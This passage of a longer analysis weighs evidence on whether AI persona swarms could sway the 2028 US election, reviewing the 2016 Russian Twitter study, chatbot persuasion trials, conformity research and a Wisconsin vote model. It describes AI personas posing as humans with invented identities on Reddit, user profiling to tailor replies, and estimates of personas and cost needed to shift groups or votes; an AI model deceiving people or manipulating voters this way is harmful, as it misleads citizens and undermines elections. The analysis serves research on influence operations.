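If a law required platforms to remove everything such a detector flagged, some communities would lose nearly a third of their channels and others none. The authors' preferred penalty, barring noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets, would avoid direct government control of posts but would still give whoever enforced it great power over a platform during an election. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend auditing a detector's errors separately for each community, and Trokhymovych and colleagues say a person should review each case before a platform punishes the user. Both precautions take time, so a swarm that appeared in the last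 weeks of the 2028 campaign would have a good chance of reaching election day before the review was finished.

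## Judging whether a swarm could change opinions or votes

A swarm could go undetected until election day and still not change any votes. The best evidence for this comes from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which employees posed as ordinary Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found no sign that the campaign had changed the attitudes or votes of the people it reached.

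### The Russian Twitter campaign of 2016

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April 2016 and the eve of the election, and asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. The respondents had agreed to share their account details, so the researchers could collect eight months of posts from everyone these people followed. They searched those 1.2 billion posts for any from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns. They could tell which posts would have appeared in a person's feed, but not which the person read.

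From their sample, Eady and colleagues estimate that about 32 million American users had at least one Russian post in their feeds. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of these exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

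The researchers then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. They detected no link between exposure to Russian posts and either changes of opinion on eight issues, such as the border wall, or how far apart people thought the candidates were. The estimated effect on Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

That interval includes a small effect in Trump's favour, but it applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, 0.78% of them switching to Trump would be 0.16% of all voters, which would change a state's margin by about 0.33 points. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points and Pennsylvania by 0.72, so a change of that size would not have decided either state. It could have decided Michigan, where he won by 0.23 points, but winning Michigan alone would not have made Hillary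 Clinton president.

The *Science* article describes the study as finding no detectable effect on "opinions or turnout". That is slightly too broad, because Eady and colleagues counted staying at home only as part of a wider measure that also included switching sides and voting for a third party. They could have missed a small effect on turnout alone. They also studied only one platform. Because users weren't randomly assigned to see the Russian posts, the study can't establish cause and effect as an experiment could.

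### Whether the authors' reply works

Schroeder and colleagues have two answers to the 2016 result: human labour held the campaign back, and the Russians also wanted to spread distrust.

The first answer doesn't fit the data well. 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in respondents' feeds, so most of the agency's accounts had almost no audience. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came from reposts by accounts that people followed, not directly from the Russian accounts. The agency's main problem seems to have been getting real people to repost its content. A swarm that wrote a hundred times as much would have the same problem unless its personas were also better at winning followers.

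A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Eady and colleagues measured a campaign that mostly reached committed Republicans, and they acknowledge that the result could well have been different with another audience. If AI agents could get into groups of undecided voters, the 2016 study would be much weaker evidence about the agents' effect. But ordinary campaigns also try to reach undecided voters and usually change few minds. Eady and colleagues cite an analysis of campaign advertising that estimated the ads' effect on vote choice at 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

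The second answer is harder to refute because the study didn't measure trust in elections. The Russian campaign could have made Americans more suspicious of the result without winning votes for Trump. But this is a different claim from the one about changing opinions of candidates, and the 2016 data don't support it either.

### What a chatbot can do in a conversation

The case for expecting more from AI rests mainly on experiments with chatbots. The *Science* article cites a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. This was impressive because belief in conspiracy theories is hard to change. But the chatbot used facts to correct a false belief, which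 may be easier than turning somebody against a candidate they like.

One of two larger studies that followed in 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people in Britain took part, and their views moved by about 10 points on average on a 0-to-100 scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model.

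The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. This weakens one part of the case that swarms could change opinions, since Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to gain an advantage by tailoring messages to each community. A persona may still need the right slang to be accepted in a group, but the slang might not make its arguments more convincing.

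*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between real candidates before national elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Trump. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump.

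Changes in how people said they would vote were smaller. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after people talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects, perhaps because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump. Votes in a US presidential election may therefore be among the harder ones to change.

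Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote. Talking to a chatbot that supported their own candidate raised their stated likelihood by about 2.5 points out of 100. Talking to the other candidate's chatbot didn't significantly lower it, even though that chatbot was instructed to discourage them from voting. This is some evidence that argument alone rarely persuades people to stay at home. A swarm could also lie about when or where to vote, which the experiment didn't test.

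*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers. The researchers offered cash prizes and paid the debaters for time to prepare. Across 10 British policy issues, AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. But when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, most of the effect had gone.

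In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In their second experiment, people who talked to an AI about a real petition were 19.7 points more likely to sign it than people who talked to an AI about something neutral. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions didn't win the most signatures. The effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause. A swarm might therefore be better at getting sympathisers to act than at converting opponents, though signing a petition is much easier than voting.

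The table compares these trials with a field experiment from November 2026.

| Trial | Method | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversations about 707 political issues | About 10 points out of 100 | Not included here |
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | About six minutes with a chatbot supporting a candidate | 1.4 to 2.1 points on stated vote | About a third of the change in candidate preference after one month |
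| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | A median of 14 minutes on a policy issue | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | About seven minutes on a real petition | 12.8 to 19.7 points on signing | Not included here |
| Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot | About 1 point on a yes-or-no policy question | Not included here |

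The one-month figure for the American experiment comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study.

### From a paid conversation to a stranger's post

Most of these trials paid people to talk to a chatbot. In the American election experiment, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A voter scrolling through Facebook has no reason to spend 14 minutes talking to a retired bus driver they don't know. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The summary doesn't explain how they were asked, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most people would decline.

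Kalla's experiment is the best test so far of what happens outside such conversations. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much.

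This is strong evidence that the earlier trials exaggerate the danger from ordinary chatbots. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because Kalla's chatbot discussed the subject only when users raised it, and it was a single chatbot. A swarm could raise the subject every day and have 20 personas agree. But a persona that talks about postal ballots every day is also easier to ignore and easier for a platform to detect.

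An AI posing as a person in a Facebook group would also lose some of its advantage, because writing 300 words in a second would give it away. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait about 90 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It still moved people's views by nearly 10 points, so an AI persona could be as persuasive as a very good human debater while holding thousands of conversations at once.

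*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports another possible disadvantage of posing as human. Everyone in its experiments talked to an AI, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a person. Those participants argued back more and changed their minds less. Many people apparently see no point in arguing with a machine because they think it can't change its mind. The experiments used harmless subjects, such as the best time of day to exercise, and people might be more defensive with an AI that attacked their preferred candidate.

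However, hiding the purpose of a conversation helps the persuader. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people changed their minds less when a notice told them beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them. A swarm persona would hide its intent to persuade, which would probably make it more persuasive, but it would also hide that it is an AI, which would probably make it less so. No experiment here measures the combined effect.

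Some writers have concluded that AI persuasion works only in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, and they aren't. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, writes more tentatively that AI "probably" doesn't beat professionals in the real world and that it is surprisingly hard to know. Linch's tentative view is better supported because few people have measured AI persuasion outside experiments, which could partly explain the lack of visible effects.

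### Fake majorities

All of these trials tested a single persuader. Synthetic consensus would instead work by making people misjudge how many others hold a view. That wouldn't require a 14-minute conversation, since people might need only a few seconds to notice that everyone in a group seems to agree.

In classic experiments on conformity from the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People working alone almost never made a mistake, but with the actors present, about 37% of answers followed the majority. Three actors had nearly as much effect as a larger group. But when one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by about three-quarters.

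These results suggest that a swarm might achieve most of its effect with three or four personas in a discussion, rather than thousands. They also suggest that the effect would be fragile, since real political groups usually contain somebody who disagrees. But Asch's students had to answer aloud in front of the others, and some said later that they had known the right answer. Someone reading a Facebook group at home can ignore the majority without consequence.

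In a later experiment, reported in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly added a single fake vote to some of 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site. After a fake positive vote, the next reader was 32% more likely to vote for the comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Other users corrected the fake negative votes. The effect of the positive votes supports the idea that a swarm could make its posts look popular by liking them, but the researchers measured votes on comments, not political beliefs.

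The quality of the arguments matters too. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019) describes an experiment in which three strong arguments were more persuasive when three people each made one than when one person made all three. The result reversed when the arguments were weak. A swarm that filled a discussion with weak arguments might therefore make its position less persuasive.

AI agents can exert some group pressure as well. In a small experiment by Tianqi Song and colleagues, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, people changed their views more after talking to several AI agents than after hearing the same content from one. Participants knew they were talking to AI, so the pressure didn't depend on mistaking the agents for people. No published experiment appears to have secretly placed AI personas in a group for months and then measured how its members voted. The simulations in *IO Factory* can't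 fill this gap, because the people in them are simulated too.

In earlier experiments with people, a minority of 25% was enough to overturn a group's convention. To reach that share in a group with 200 real members, an operator would need 67 personas. With 5,000 personas that each joined one group, the operator could reach it in roughly 75 groups, which together have 15,000 real members. The swarm could reach more people if personas joined several groups, and fewer personas per group might be enough to create a false impression of agreement. But the experiments rewarded people for agreeing on a name for a picture, and voters have no such reason to match their neighbours.

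### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a field test of AI personas is a secret experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version, a second AI model read the earlier posts of the person who had started the discussion and guessed their age, gender and politics, so that the first model could tailor its reply.

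The forum lets people award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the paper.

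The deception raises serious ethical problems because people discussed painful subjects with somebody they believed had lived through them, and the researchers didn't let them choose whether to do so with an AI. It also makes the result harder to interpret. If a comment by an invented rape survivor changed someone's mind, the false life story may have mattered more than the AI's argument. A swarm operator could use that effect, but it isn't evidence that AI argues better than people.

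The numbers have other weaknesses. People on r/changemyview have asked to hear opposing arguments, which very few voters do. A delta may be a polite thank-you for a good point, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted. The human rate was easy to beat because it included quick or careless comments. The accounts also didn't run by themselves, since the researchers reviewed their comments before posting them. The team never published a final paper, so outsiders can't check how much these problems affected the result.

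The experiment still shows that AI personas could take part in a large political forum for months without causing public alarm. Its results are compatible with Kalla's finding that hidden persuasion barely works, because the Reddit personas argued openly and lied only about who they were, whereas Kalla's chatbot hid the fact that it was trying to persuade anyone. A swarm might therefore be most persuasive where people expect an argument, although many people there have already made up their minds.

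### From exposure to votes in Wisconsin

Trump's margin in Wisconsin in 2016 was 22,748 votes. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so 11,375 switches from Trump to Clinton would have reversed the result. A swarm's effect on the margin can be written as:

Change in margin = 2 × voters reached × share in the decisive state × net share who switch

The net share is the percentage who switch in the operator's favour minus the percentage who switch the other way. Suppose a swarm reaches 10 million voters across the country. Wisconsin had about 2.2% of the national vote, so about 220,000 of those voters would live there. If the net share were 1%, which is the effect of Kalla's hidden persuasion on a policy question, the margin would change by 2 × 10,000,000 × 0.022 × 0.01, or 4,400 votes, about a fifth of what the operator would need.

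The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The 2% rate is close to the change in stated vote after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot. The 0.1% rate is a guess at the effect of posts that people mostly scroll past.

| Scenario | Wisconsin voters affected | Net share who switch | Change in margin | Share of the 22,748 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National reach, posts mostly ignored | 220,000 | 0.1% | 440 | 2% |
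| National reach, effect as in Kalla's experiment | 220,000 | 1% | 4,400 | 19% |
| Campaign aimed at Wisconsin | 1,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 | 88% |
| A full conversation with each of them | 1,000,000 | 2% | 40,000 | 176% |
| The same, but only a third of the effect lasts | 1,000,000 | 0.67% | 13,300 | 59% |
| A million approached, 0.9% agree to talk | 9,000 | 2% | 360 | 2% |

Only the fourth scenario reverses the result, and it requires conversations with about a third of the people who voted in Wisconsin, just before election day. The last scenario keeps the same persuasive AI and the same million voters but assumes that only 73 in 8,000 people will talk politics with an AI, which reduces the change in the margin from 40,000 votes to 360. The number of voters who will engage with a persona therefore matters far more than how persuasive it is. More people might talk to a persona they believed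 was human, but nobody has measured how many.

A swarm could decide a very close election by changing only a few hundred votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 voters switching from Bush to Gore would have changed the outcome. But an operator can't know two years ahead which state will be that close, and preparing personas for seven or eight possible states would leave fewer for each.

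Cost estimates suggest a similar limit. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, switching 11,375 voters would cost about $550,000 to $850,000 with AI and about $1.1 million by traditional methods. Presidential campaigns spend much more than that in a single swing state, but this rarely guarantees a win, because their opponents are spending too, the most easily persuaded voters soon run out, and much of the effect fades. A swarm would face the same problems.

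A swarm might change votes in 2028 without researchers being able to measure the effect. With 1,496 respondents, Eady and colleagues could only narrow the effect on Twitter users' votes to a range of about two points. To confirm an effect of 0.2 points with a similar survey, researchers would need roughly 50,000 respondents who had agreed before the campaign began to share their feeds.

### Harm without a changed vote

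A swarm could do damage without changing any votes. Eady and colleagues suggest that the biggest effect of Russia's 2016 campaign may have been "convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". They link the long argument over Russian interference to distrust of elections, which they think may have made people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. They raise this as a possibility and didn't measure it. If they are right, alarming news about swarms could help the operators by increasing distrust of elections, even if the swarms themselves achieved nothing.

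Operators may also care more about what people discuss than what they believe. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, the Russian network that researchers linked to the fake video of James Talarico. The Clemson team traced invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. A voter who searches for such a story may decide it is false, but has still spent time on a subject the operators chose. During a campaign, that attention could keep a damaging subject in the news or push another one out.

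Harassment works without persuading voters. If a thousand personas abuse a county election official until the official resigns, only the official's behaviour has to change. Schroeder and colleagues consider this a serious danger. The small effects found in persuasion trials are not evidence for or against it, because none of the trials studied people under attack.

Renée DiResta, who has studied Russian influence campaigns since the 2016 election, drew a similar distinction in October 2026. She accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Evidence about AI's ability to produce such campaigns has improved a great deal since the *Science* article, and now includes agents running about 1,000 accounts in Israel. There is also better evidence about whether AI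 influences opinion, but it comes mostly from studies of chatbots that people chose, or were paid, to talk to.

Distrust of the election result would count under the effect test for 2028, since confidence in a result is an opinion. But researchers would have to finish surveying both the people who saw the swarm's posts and the comparison group before the news reported on the swarm, because both groups would read the coverage.
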